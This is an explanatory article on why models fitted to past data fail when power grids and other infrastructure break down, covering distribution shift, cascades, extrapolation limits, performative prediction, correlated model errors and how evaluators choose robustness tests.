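# How AI systems fail when infrastructure and other complex systems break down

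## What it means for conditions to fall outside an AI system's training data

Most AI systems in use today learn from examples. Instead of writing rules, engineers collect records of past situations and what followed, and a fitting procedure adjusts the system until its outputs closely match the records. Such systems forecast electricity demand, predict storms, and drive some cars. The records come mostly from normal times, when power lines carried current, traffic lights changed, and temperatures stayed within their usual range. When much of this breaks down, the system can face situations unlike anything in its records, and years of good performance become a poor guide to what it will do. In December 2025, for example, driverless taxis stopped mid-ride across San Francisco during a blackout (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

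### How a model learns from examples

The French electricity company EDF forecasts demand mainly with generalized additive models, which are sums of curves, one for each input or small group of inputs. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, built one from public data. Simplified, it reads:

load = constant + f₁(type of day) + f₂(time of year) + f₃(temperature) + f₄(load one day and one week earlier) + noise

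Load is the power that customers draw at a given moment. A computer chooses the model's parameters, the numbers that set the shapes of its curves, to minimize the squared differences between the formula's output and the recorded load, with a penalty for curves that bend too sharply. Obst and colleagues used half-hourly French records from January 2012 to August 2019 as the model's training data. Training a neural network works in much the same way, but with many more parameters and far fewer restrictions on shape.

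Engineers then measure accuracy by running the fitted model on examples not used to fit it. In normal times, models of this type miss French demand by about 1% on average. Let p be the process that produced the training and test examples, each a pair of an input x and an outcome y, and let q be the process that produces cases where the model is used. The test estimates the average error under p, but the user needs the average error under q. The result carries over if p and q are the same, but if they differ, a larger test only makes the estimate of the error under p more precise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the belief that training, testing and operation share one distribution the closed-world assumption, and notes that developers often make it.

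Good results under the training distribution p do not show which formula a model has learned. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares a sine wave with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −3 and 3 the curves differ by at most about 0.004, so modest measurement noise can hide the difference from any test confined to that range. At 6.28 the sine is back near zero, while the polynomial has reached about 12. The paper proves more generally that when noise dominates, no test inside the training distribution can tell such candidates apart.

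How a model behaves outside its training data depends on its design. The output of one common type of neural network is made of straight pieces joined at bends, and according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the outermost piece continues indefinitely past the last bend. The paper fits such networks to y = x² on the range from −3 to 3. A straight line that continues from x = 3 at the curve's slope there reaches 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The network computes such an answer with the same arithmetic it uses for accurate ones, and nothing in the output shows that it is an extrapolation.

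Extrapolation, meaning prediction beyond the range of the training data, is sometimes possible. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves rates at which learning can reduce error outside the training distribution, even under large shifts. The guarantee covers certain holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their behaviour in one region determines their behaviour elsewhere. It does not cover relationships with sudden jumps, which are common when infrastructure breaks down.

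### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used, or, in the notation above, between p and q. A case is out-of-distribution if p would produce it very rarely or never. A shift can occur without such cases, because familiar cases may appear in new proportions.

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by factoring the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y. The joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y | x), which is how often each input occurs times how likely each outcome is given that input. It also equals p(y) · p(x | y), which starts from the outcomes instead. Each standard kind of shift, as defined in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other unchanged.

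| Kind of shift | Technical name | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs change | Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | How likely each outcome is, given the input |
| The mix of outcomes changes | Label shift, or prior probability shift | How often each outcome occurs | Which inputs accompany a given outcome |
| The relationship changes | Concept shift | How likely each outcome is, given the input | How often each input occurs |

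A heatwave can push a model's inputs outside the range of its training data. Suppose an electricity demand model's records stop at 38°C and a new summer brings 43°C. Customers still respond to heat by running air conditioners, but the model may predict that demand keeps rising at temperatures where real demand levels off because every air conditioner is already on. *Learning to Test* (2026) names large data centres, variable renewable output and extreme weather as sources of new operating conditions on a grid.

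A change in the mix of outcomes matters most for models that diagnose faults. Suppose that a pattern of readings appears in 80% of cases of real line damage and 10% of harmless flickers, and that in a normal month one alarm in twenty comes from damage. By Bayes' rule, the chance of damage given the pattern is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. During a storm, damage might account for half of all alarms. Damage and flickers still produce the pattern at the same rates as before, but the chance of damage given the pattern rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. A model fitted to quiet months still puts it at 30%. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) associates this kind of shift with problems in which the outcome causes the readings, as a disease causes symptoms. Electrical faults likewise cause the readings used to diagnose them.

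The French lockdown of March 2020 changed the relationship between the forecasting inputs and electricity demand. The date and temperature gave little sign of anything unusual, but with businesses shut, the daily demand curve on a Tuesday came to resemble a Saturday's. Obst and colleagues report that errors rose from around 1% to around 5% in the first few weeks and that experts had to correct the forecasts. More years of data would hardly have helped because, as *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) points out, the present grid had never been through anything similar. This kind of shift is also harder to catch than a 43°C day, which an operator can spot from the input alone, because a changed relationship may not show until the outcomes are known.

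### Thresholds, feedback loops and cascades

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the final sequence of events to the second. That sequence includes most of the ways infrastructure fails abruptly.

A *threshold* is a value at which a small change in some condition produces a large change in outcome. Protection equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set limit, so a slight rise in voltage can cut the generator's output from full power to zero. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the voltages at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

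A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects through which a change strengthens or weakens itself, as when a thermostat counteracts a change in temperature. The Spanish loop strengthened changes in voltage. Many generators were absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work but affects voltage. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed other generators over their limits.

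The result was a *cascade*, a sequence of failures in which each one puts load or stress on other parts and makes them fail. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21 all of Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic defences cut off customers but could not stop a collapse driven by excessive voltage. Under the official North American definition, which PS-Wiki's *Cascading* quotes, a sequence of failures is a cascade only if the losses also spread beyond an area that studies had fixed in advance.

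A tripped generator can reconnect once the voltage falls, but a system that passes a *tipping point* moves to a different state and may not return when the condition reverses. In *Appendix 1 glossary*, Abrams, Lenton and colleagues (2023) stress that tipping points involve thresholds, but thresholds are a much broader class. Warm-water coral reefs are a current example of a tipping point. Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025) puts the central estimate for the reefs' tipping point at 1.2°C of global warming, and warming has already reached about 1.4°C.

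In a *common-cause failure*, one event causes many parts to fail at once, as when an ice storm brings down a dozen power lines in a night. The ISO definition in IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure* requires that the failures not be consequences of one another, which distinguishes them from a cascade. Common causes invalidate the usual calculation of how reliable backups are. If each of two lines is out of service one hour in a thousand, independently of the other, both are out one hour in a million, but that figure doesn't hold if one storm can hit both.

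### Why breakdowns bring all three shifts together

For a model monitoring the Spanish grid during those twenty-four seconds, the inputs would have changed as voltages climbed out of their ordinary range. The mix of outcomes would also have changed, because overvoltage disconnections, normally rare, came one after another. And each lost generator or line altered the grid itself, so the same demand led to different voltages and flows.

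Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, examine models that predict the voltages and flows on a power network from its generation and demand. Losing even one line changes the correct predictions for the same inputs, and the models' errors often grow ten- to a hundredfold. Giving a model the new network layout as an extra input did not solve the problem.

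In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on one layout of a standard 14-node test grid, then changed the layout, the pattern of loads, or both. Depending on the model, between 10% and 22% of answers met the paper's practical standard of physical consistency when only the layout changed, but none did when both changed. Some of this drop may come from harder layouts rather than the combination, because the combined test used only the twenty most altered layouts. The models were also weak even when trained on all fifty layouts, with no more than about a fifth of any model's answers meeting the standard.

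Training data seldom prepare a model for these conditions. Hodge and colleagues note that some cases are too dangerous, expensive or rare to collect. Past breakdowns also become less useful as examples, because operators change equipment and rules after a blackout, as ENTSO-E's panel recommends for Spain and Portugal, and the next failure happens on a grid that has changed. There is also little time to adapt a model during a breakdown. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) observes that many methods for forecasting rare events need substantial retraining, careful expert work or labelled data from the new conditions, which is often impractical in an emergency.

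### Four jobs an AI system may have

How much harm a shift in conditions does, and how soon anyone notices, depends on the system's job. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, includes examples of all four jobs that matter for infrastructure.

ERCOT already uses learned models to forecast how much charge Texas's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. A persistent error eventually comes to light when the forecasts are compared with what happened, but the harm occurs before then, for instance because operators kept too little generation in reserve.

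A surrogate is a learned model that replaces a slower physical calculation. ERCOT's calculation of how to run the grid safely and economically takes so long that it limits how many situations staff can study in real time, and a surrogate might let them study more. Surrogates typically fail by producing an answer that looks like a solution but breaks the laws of physics. Liu and colleagues found many predictions that had small voltage errors but failed their physical checks. Engineers can always check a surrogate by running the exact calculation, but doing so every time would eliminate the time savings.

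A diagnostic model typically picks a cause from a fixed list, so unless it has some way to reject unfamiliar cases, it will attribute a new kind of fault to one of the causes on that list. Such mistakes can stay hidden because no later measurement automatically exposes them. ERCOT's rule-based check for faulty market prices, which it is replacing with a machine-learning tool, could leave problems undetected for more than six months.

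When an AI system acts in the world, its errors can compound. A controller that disconnects the wrong power line gets its next inputs from a grid in worse condition, possibly further from its training data. Waiting also has consequences because the grid keeps changing. ERCOT lists restoring power after a blackout among the possible uses of systems that learn by trial and error.

Real products often combine these jobs. Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and a misreading at the understanding stage directly affects what the system decides.

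An evaluator has to establish how well a system will do its job under conditions missing from its training data, and what will happen when it does the job badly. The evaluator starts with why fitted models miss thresholds, feedback loops and cascades, because those reasons suggest which breakdowns to list and how to measure robustness against them. Next come tests on record-breaking weather, tipping points, grid outages and unfamiliar loads, cascading blackouts, and language-model agents that face such blackouts. No set of tests covers every breakdown, so the evaluator must also ask how operators will notice that conditions have changed and whether they can update the model in time. The evaluator can check the answers against a real case, San Francisco's stalled taxis. Nobody can decide where the system may be used, or which doubts need further evidence, until these steps are done.

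## Why models fitted to past data miss thresholds, feedback loops and cascades

Three parallel power lines supply a town and share its demand equally. Each can carry 100 units of power, and protection equipment disconnects any line that carries more. If one line fails, the other two each carry half the demand, so both disconnect if the town's demand exceeds 200 units.

At a demand of 190 units, the failure of one line raises the load on each remaining line from about 63 units to 95, and nobody in the town notices. At 205, the same failure raises the load to 102.5, both remaining lines disconnect, and the town loses all 205 units. The threshold is a demand of 200, above which a single line failure cuts off the town's entire supply.

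*An Introduction to Breakdown Phenomena in Disordered Systems* traces models in which parts share a load equally to Peirce in 1926. *Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model* (Yağan, 2015) applies a version to power lines. If all lines carry the same load and each has spare capacity equal to a fraction α of that load, the system survives the loss of up to α/(1 + α) of its lines. At a demand of 200, the town's lines each carry about 67 units and could carry half as much again, so α is 0.5 and the limit is one line in three. Yağan also identified conditions under which an initial loss causes no further failures up to the limit, but beyond it all the remaining lines fail. This makes robustness, in Yağan's words, "unpredictable from previous data". Equal sharing is a reasonable approximation because an outage on a real grid changes flows far away as well as nearby,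 although the lost load falls more heavily on some lines than on others.

Suppose the town's operator has 46 records of single line failures, one at each whole-number demand from 150 to 195. The remaining lines never carried more than 97.5 units each, so every recorded failure was harmless. An analyst fits three models to the records: a straight line, a decision tree and a neural network. The decision tree sorts cases into groups by yes-or-no questions and predicts each group's average. The neural network is of the common ReLU type, whose output consists of straight pieces. Each model predicts how much demand the town loses and how much load each remaining line carries once the system settles.

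| At a demand of 205 | Demand lost | Load on each remaining line |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 205 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0 | 102.5 |
| Decision tree | 0 | 97.5 at most |
| ReLU network | About 0 | Probably near 102.5 |

All three models miss the blackout. The straight-line model predicts 102.5, which is wrong because a disconnected power line carries nothing, but an engineer who knows that the lines can carry only 100 would recognize the danger. The tree predicts 97.5, which looks safe because it is below that limit.

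### Many rules fit the same records

The rules "a line failure never causes any loss", "everything is lost above 197" and "everything is lost above 300" all agree with the true rule on all 46 records. Analysts therefore can't choose between them by comparing their accuracy on the records or by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hold back some of the records as a test.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* gives a bound on how well any method can choose between two such rules. Let n be the number of records, σ the size of the measurement noise, and ε the typical difference between the two rules within the training range. Under any method, at least one of the rules has a probability of at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) of being chosen when it is true, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More records normally raise this bound, but for the three lines ε is exactly zero, so the bound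 is Φ(0), or one half, however many records there are.

The same paper shows that a narrow strip of observations from just outside the training range can distinguish two rules if they start to diverge at the edge of that range. Such data would not help with the three lines, because failures at 196, 198 and 199 would be as harmless as the rest, and the first informative record would be a blackout. In Yağan's model, by contrast, some spreads of load across the lines produce a growing number of extra failures before the collapse, and those would appear in the records as partial damage.

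### How each kind of model continues past its data

Past records don't determine what a model should predict outside their range, so its predictions there depend on its design. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) fitted several kinds of model to a cubic curve between −2 and 2 and plotted their predictions outside that range. The linear model continued as a straight line. The tree-based model stayed constant, because a tree gives any input beyond the data the same prediction as the nearest training input. The neural network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its predictions outside that range were arbitrary.

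Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks quickly approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary ReLU networks, this happened almost as soon as inputs left the range of the training data. These networks can therefore extend a linear relationship well, but they did badly on squares, square roots and cosines. Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently; with tanh units, for example, the output levels off.

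None of these habits produces a sudden jump at 200. An analyst might therefore ask for a range that is sure to contain the truth instead of a single prediction. Shen and Meinshausen define a quantity, the *extrapolation uncertainty*, that shows when this is possible. For a given class of functions, the extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest gap, within δ of the training range, between any two functions in the class that agree on that range. For straight lines it is zero, because a line known on the training range is known everywhere. For functions whose slope never exceeds L it is 2Lδ. For functions that only rise, or only fall, it is infinite.

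An engineer can be sure that higher demand never reduces the damage from a line failure, but this alone doesn't set an upper bound on the loss at a demand of 205. A limit on how fast the loss can rise with demand would set one, but no such limit exists because the true loss jumps from zero to 200 units at the threshold.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, estimate the limit from the data instead. They assume that a function changes no faster outside the training range than it does at its steepest point inside it, and use this to calculate a lower and an upper bound for every new input. The bounds normally widen with distance from the data, which usefully warns the analyst that the prediction is less certain. But in the example the recorded loss never changes, so the steepest slope is zero, both bounds at 205 are zero, and the method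 gives a zero-width interval at the wrong answer. Pfister and Bühlmann state that the bounds hold only if the assumption does, but the analyst could not tell from the 46 records that it fails here.

Noise in a model's inputs can help reveal what happens beyond the recorded range. Suppose the recorded demand is an hourly average and the true demand at the moment of failure can be 10 units higher or lower. Some failures recorded at 195 would then have happened at 203, so the records would contain a few blackouts. Errors in measuring the lost load would not provide this evidence. Shen and Meinshausen base their method, engression, on this difference. It learns the whole spread of outcomes at each input, not just the average, and uses the spread to infer outcomes beyond the training range. In a test on air pollution data, they trained models to predict one pollutant from another, using only the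 lowest quarter of the input pollutant's readings. Engression stayed accurate for some way past the training range, while the predictions of ordinary networks scattered widely. Its guarantees require a smooth, steadily rising or falling relationship, so they don't cover a jump, although the hourly averages in the example would still reveal one.

### Feedback loops can hide a second state

A feedback loop that amplifies changes can give a system two stable states. A power grid in normal operation recovers from small disturbances, but a blacked-out grid tends to stay that way because power stations need electricity to restart. Operators have years of records from normal operation and perhaps a few hours from blackouts.

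*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) considers systems described by differential equations, and models flexible enough to represent any such system. It proves that when the data come from only one state of a system, infinitely many of these models reproduce that state without error but get a second, unrecorded state wrong by at least some fixed amount. As with the three lines, more data from the recorded state do not help.

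Göring and colleagues had proved only that bad models exist, so they also ran experiments to see whether training produces them. They trained three leading types of model, 50 times each, on data from one state of a simple oscillator with two resting states. The models reproduced that state but failed on the other. The same types of model could learn both states when the data covered both.

In another experiment, Göring and colleagues took models that already reproduced both states and continued training them on data from only one. The error on that state barely changed, but the error on the other rose about twentyfold. A model that has learned from a rare breakdown could lose what it learned in the same way after months of updates on normal operation, unless its developers keep the breakdown in the training data.

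### The deciding variable may be missing

So far, demand alone has determined the outcome. Now suppose that crews sometimes take one line out for maintenance and the records don't show it. That leaves two lines in service. If one of them fails, the other has to carry the whole town, and any demand above 100 causes a blackout. The records can then contain two entries with a demand of 170, one with nothing lost and the other with all 170 lost.

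A model whose only input is demand cannot distinguish these cases. If 5% of failures happen during maintenance, a model trained to minimize squared error will predict the average loss of 8.5 units, which never occurs. Better fitting won't help, because the inputs lack the necessary information.

A model needs a record of how many lines were in service, but it can't learn the effect of that number if it was three in every record. Xu and colleagues tested neural networks on relationships that were linear in every input. The networks extrapolated well when the training examples varied in all directions, but made much larger errors when one input had the same value in every example. Many infrastructure measurements vary little because operators work hard to keep voltage, frequency and water pressure close to constant.

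### The relationship itself may change

After a fire, the operator lowers the limit at which the protection equipment disconnects a line from 100 units to 90. The threshold for a blackout falls from 200 to 180. Demand and all the model's inputs are unchanged, but a failure when demand is 185 now blacks out the town. Because of this concept shift, blackouts can happen at levels of demand where the model has always been right.

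*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a bound that separates this problem from the others. In simplified form:

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + difference between the inputs + difference between the rules

The third term measures how much the true outcome for a given input has changed. For the three lines, the first two terms are zero, so all the risk comes from the third. A monitoring system that compares only inputs can estimate the second term but not the third. The sum is an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that a model will fail.

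*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) starts from the point that success depends on similarities between the training and test distributions, and examines what must be assumed about those distributions for learning to work. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later work by Ben-David and Urner on how many examples a learner needs. In general, the complexity of the model alone does not limit that number. The learner must also have some data from the new conditions, and during a cascade those data arrive while the damage is happening.

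### A forecast can change what it predicts

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. If a navigation app recommends the fastest route to enough drivers, the route fills up and stops being the fastest, an example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Researchers call this *performative prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the formal version, which differs from ordinary learning in one place:

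ordinary risk of model θ = average loss of θ on data from D

performative risk of model θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

D is a fixed distribution of cases. D(θ) is the distribution that results once people start using the model with parameters θ.

Suppose that demand in the town will reach 205 units and that a storm is certain to bring down one line. The operator cuts demand by 10 units whenever the forecast chance of a blackout is 50% or more. Any forecast the model publishes will be wrong, because a forecast of 50% or more leads to the cut, which lowers demand to 195 and prevents the blackout, while a lower forecast leads to no cut and a certain blackout.

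In the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one forecast comes true if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast. The operator's policy does not meet this condition because a tiny change in the forecast around 50% switches the outcome from blackout to no blackout.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can get around this problem by randomizing, even when the response to a forecast changes abruptly. The town's model could publish 49.9% half of the time and 50.1% the other half. Blackouts would follow half of the forecasts, as predicted, and the model would pass any accuracy check too coarse to separate the two numbers. But the forecast would be about 50% every time, so it would not help the operator tell which evenings will have blackouts.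 Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass very demanding checks of this type and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The most useful forecast for the operator is a 90% warning that proves wrong because someone acted on it and prevented the blackout.

If a warning leads an operator to prevent a failure, an evaluator who compares warnings with outcomes will count it as a false alarm unless the records include the operator's action. A model retrained on the same records could learn that high forecast demand is harmless. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a proportionally small change in the data. That condition can fail near a threshold, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

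### Many copies of a model err together

Ten towns like this one might buy the same model. Copies that receive the same inputs produce the same output, so the shared software would cause all ten towns to miss the same dangerous evenings.

The measurements of shared errors come mostly from language models answering questions in text, not from grid software. If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, n forecasters are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between runs of the same language model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated betting market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

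Buying models from different suppliers protects less against shared errors than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with nothing obvious in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one. A weaker second model can add more independent evidence than another strong one, but the most independent group in that study did not always give the most accurate majority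 vote.

Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk that everything fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 language models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine the rate of joint failure, whatever the sample size. That rate limits the accuracy of any scheme that votes among the models or picks one of their answers, because no such scheme can be right when every answer is wrong.

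*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a serious objection to some of this evidence. It argues that models agree "too much" only relative to an assumption about how often independent models would agree, and that different reasonable assumptions can make the excess almost disappear. For instance, many models would get hard questions wrong even if the models had nothing in common. The objection matters to anyone who blames shared training or shared suppliers for the agreement, but much less to the example of the ten towns. A demand of 205 is a hard question of this kind, because the straight line, the tree and the network all predict that nothing will be lost, even though they share no code.

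### What can supply the missing information

Pfister and Bühlmann call extrapolation "impossible without additional extrapolation assumptions", and they sort the usual assumptions into three groups: a formula for the whole relationship, a general property such as smoothness or periodicity, and a mechanism. Under this theory, a model can still predict accurately past a threshold, but only with information from outside the 46 records.

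In the three-line example, a developer can easily supply the mechanism by having the network learn only the load on each remaining line and adding a fixed rule that disconnects any line above 100. The network then has to extrapolate a linear relationship, which ReLU networks often do well. At a total load of 205, it predicts about 102.5 per line, and the rule disconnects the remaining lines. Xu and colleagues found that the same approach worked for networks that operate on graphs, such as those that find the shortest route through a set of connections. When they built the necessary non-linear steps into the network, it worked on larger graphs than any in its training data.

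Göring and colleagues obtained an even stronger result for a method that builds equations from a list of candidate terms. If the list contains the right terms, data from one state are usually enough to recover the other. For their oscillator, a model missing a single cubic term was accurate only near its training data. They note that nobody has the complete list for climate or the brain.

A model can also learn from similar cases in other places if it receives them in a comparable form. Suppose a smaller town has three lines of 50 units each, and a line failure there caused a blackout at a demand of 102. In raw units, that record seems contradictory because the first town has survived line failures at demands of 150 and more. The records are consistent when demand is expressed as a share of the remaining lines' capacity. The smaller town's blackout came at 102%, and a line failure at a demand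 of 205 in the first town would produce 102.5%.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* shows how much the form of the inputs matters. It tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on a sine wave. Outside the training range, the model's error was 226% with the raw input and 0.1% with the input's sine and cosine. The right form was not always enough. On a squared relationship, taking logarithms cut the error of a simple linear fit to about 3%, but TabPFN's stayed at 85% because its predictions never left the range of outcomes in its training examples.

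Statistics can also extend the records in a more limited way. Extreme value theory, which Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review, describes how often a quantity exceeds levels that it has rarely or never reached. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high level u approximately follow one family of curves:

P(demand > x, given demand > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

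Here σ sets the scale and γ determines how slowly large values become rarer. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). Suppose the town's daily peak passes 180 on 2% of days, by 8 units on average, and γ is zero. The chance of passing 200 on a given day is then 0.02 × e^(−2.5), or about one in 600, so such a day is likely within two years if the pattern of demand doesn't change. The formula doesn't describe what a line failure would do on that day, and the records of lost load can't be extrapolated in the same way because they are all zeros.

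The remaining option is for an engineer who knows how the lines share load to simulate failures at demands of 201, 205 and 250 and add them to the training data. Any of the three models could then learn that these demands are dangerous. But if the simulator left out maintenance, the model would learn that 170 is always safe, so engineers need to decide which breakdowns to include before they generate the data.

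## Listing the possible breakdowns and choosing how to measure robustness

A test covers only the conditions someone chose to include, so an evaluator lists the possible breakdowns before picking the tests. For the town with three power lines, the list should include demand above 200 units, one line failing while another is out for maintenance, and a storm that brings down two lines at once. It should also include a storm that knocks out the meters, because the model gets its inputs from them. The 46 records contain none of these events.

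### Defining the conditions a system should handle

Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its *operational design domain*. The term comes from car safety, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). A driverless car's domain might specify types of road, speeds and weather. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a model that finds bad welds in photographs. Experts set numerical limits on brightness, rotation (at most 30 degrees either way) and shift (at most 5 millimetres).

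Regulators now expect a similar definition for driverless vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a draft UN regulation required manufacturers to describe the domain and present a *safety case*. This is an organized argument that they have found and reduced the hazards and tested the vehicle enough for its intended use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is also built around a safety case.

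A breakdown is harder to specify than the angle of a photograph. Developers often use machine learning precisely because nobody can write down the full range of conditions, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* points out. The whole system may also have to work in conditions that its learned component has never met. For aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore defines the two domains separately, in tables. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise distinguishes inputs inside the design domain from inputs that match the training distribution. A comparison for the town might look like this:

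| Condition | What the operator needs | What the training records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 to 230 units | 150 to 195 units |
| Lines in service before the failure | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Lines lost at once | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Load at which a line disconnects | 90 or 100 units | 100 units |
| Age of the demand reading | Up to an hour | Under a minute |
| Staff | One operator with several emergencies | A normal shift |

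Wherever the two columns differ, the evaluator needs to run a test, or the operator has to accept a narrower domain. The table should include staff because people are part of how the system works. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which proposes design domains for AI systems in general, includes human roles for this reason. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the domain is part of any claim about performance, so extending the claim to new conditions requires new evidence.

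### Finding breakdowns that are not on the list

The thresholds come next, and they depend on combinations of conditions. For example, the town's blackout threshold falls when the protection limit is lower or a line is out of service. Testing one condition at a time would miss a failure at a demand of 170 during maintenance.

To find common-cause failures, engineers pick an event and list everything it would disrupt. A storm can bring down two power lines, the meters and the phone network, and block the roads that repair crews use. The AI system also depends on electricity, communications, sensors and staff, and it may lose them in the same event that makes it most useful. If the computer running the town's model has a battery that lasts two hours, it will be off for the last four hours of a six-hour blackout.

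Hazard analysis is a family of methods for finding cases missing from both the records and the first list. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through each quantity and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". For the demand reading, they use "no" to ask whether the model reuses the last value when a meter fails, and "late" to ask whether an hour-old reading of 190 could hide a rise to 205. For systems that act, engineers can also use system-theoretic process analysis to examine each command. A command to cut demand, for example, might be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or stopped too soon.

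A fault tree works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. The town loses power without warning if a line fails while demand is above the threshold, and either the model misses the danger or its warning never reaches the operator. The same storm could cause both the line failure and the lost warning, so, as with backup lines, an engineer can't simply multiply their probabilities.

No method can prove that the list is complete, so the evaluator also has to test the *fallback*, which is what the system does, or who takes over, when it cannot handle a situation. One way is to give the system nonsense inputs or no inputs at all.

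### Choosing which cases to hold out

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding first what will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and then keeping whole units of that kind out of training. An experiment with leaking pipes shows how much this choice can matter. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a model that uses pressure readings to tell whether a pipe carrying air and water has no leak, one or two. Its accuracy was 93.3% on later readings from flow conditions it had trained on. When they instead held out each of 15 flow conditions in turn, accuracy fell to 59.1% and false alarms rose from zero to 34.1% of the leak-free cases.

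The second test also withheld the flow speeds from the model's inputs, so Suleiman and colleagues checked how much this contributed to the drop. With the speeds restored, accuracy on new conditions was still only 62.6%. Holding out whole conditions therefore explains about 31 points of the 34-point drop. The test rig was only six metres long. Six of the 15 conditions had also lost their labels, which had to be inferred, but accuracy was even lower, at 50.9%, on the nine labelled conditions alone.

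| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Accuracy on more cases of the same kind | Training data may contain near-copies of the test cases |
| Held out by severity | How errors grow beyond the training range | The test stops at the most severe record |
| Held out by place | Accuracy in places without training data | The test places may be nearer or farther than those in real use |
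| Held out by whole system | Accuracy on an unfamiliar grid or pipeline | A few systems give a very uncertain average |
| Held out by time | The effect of changes since training | The test period may contain no breakdown |
| Simulated stress | Behaviour in events that have never happened | The simulator may omit what matters |

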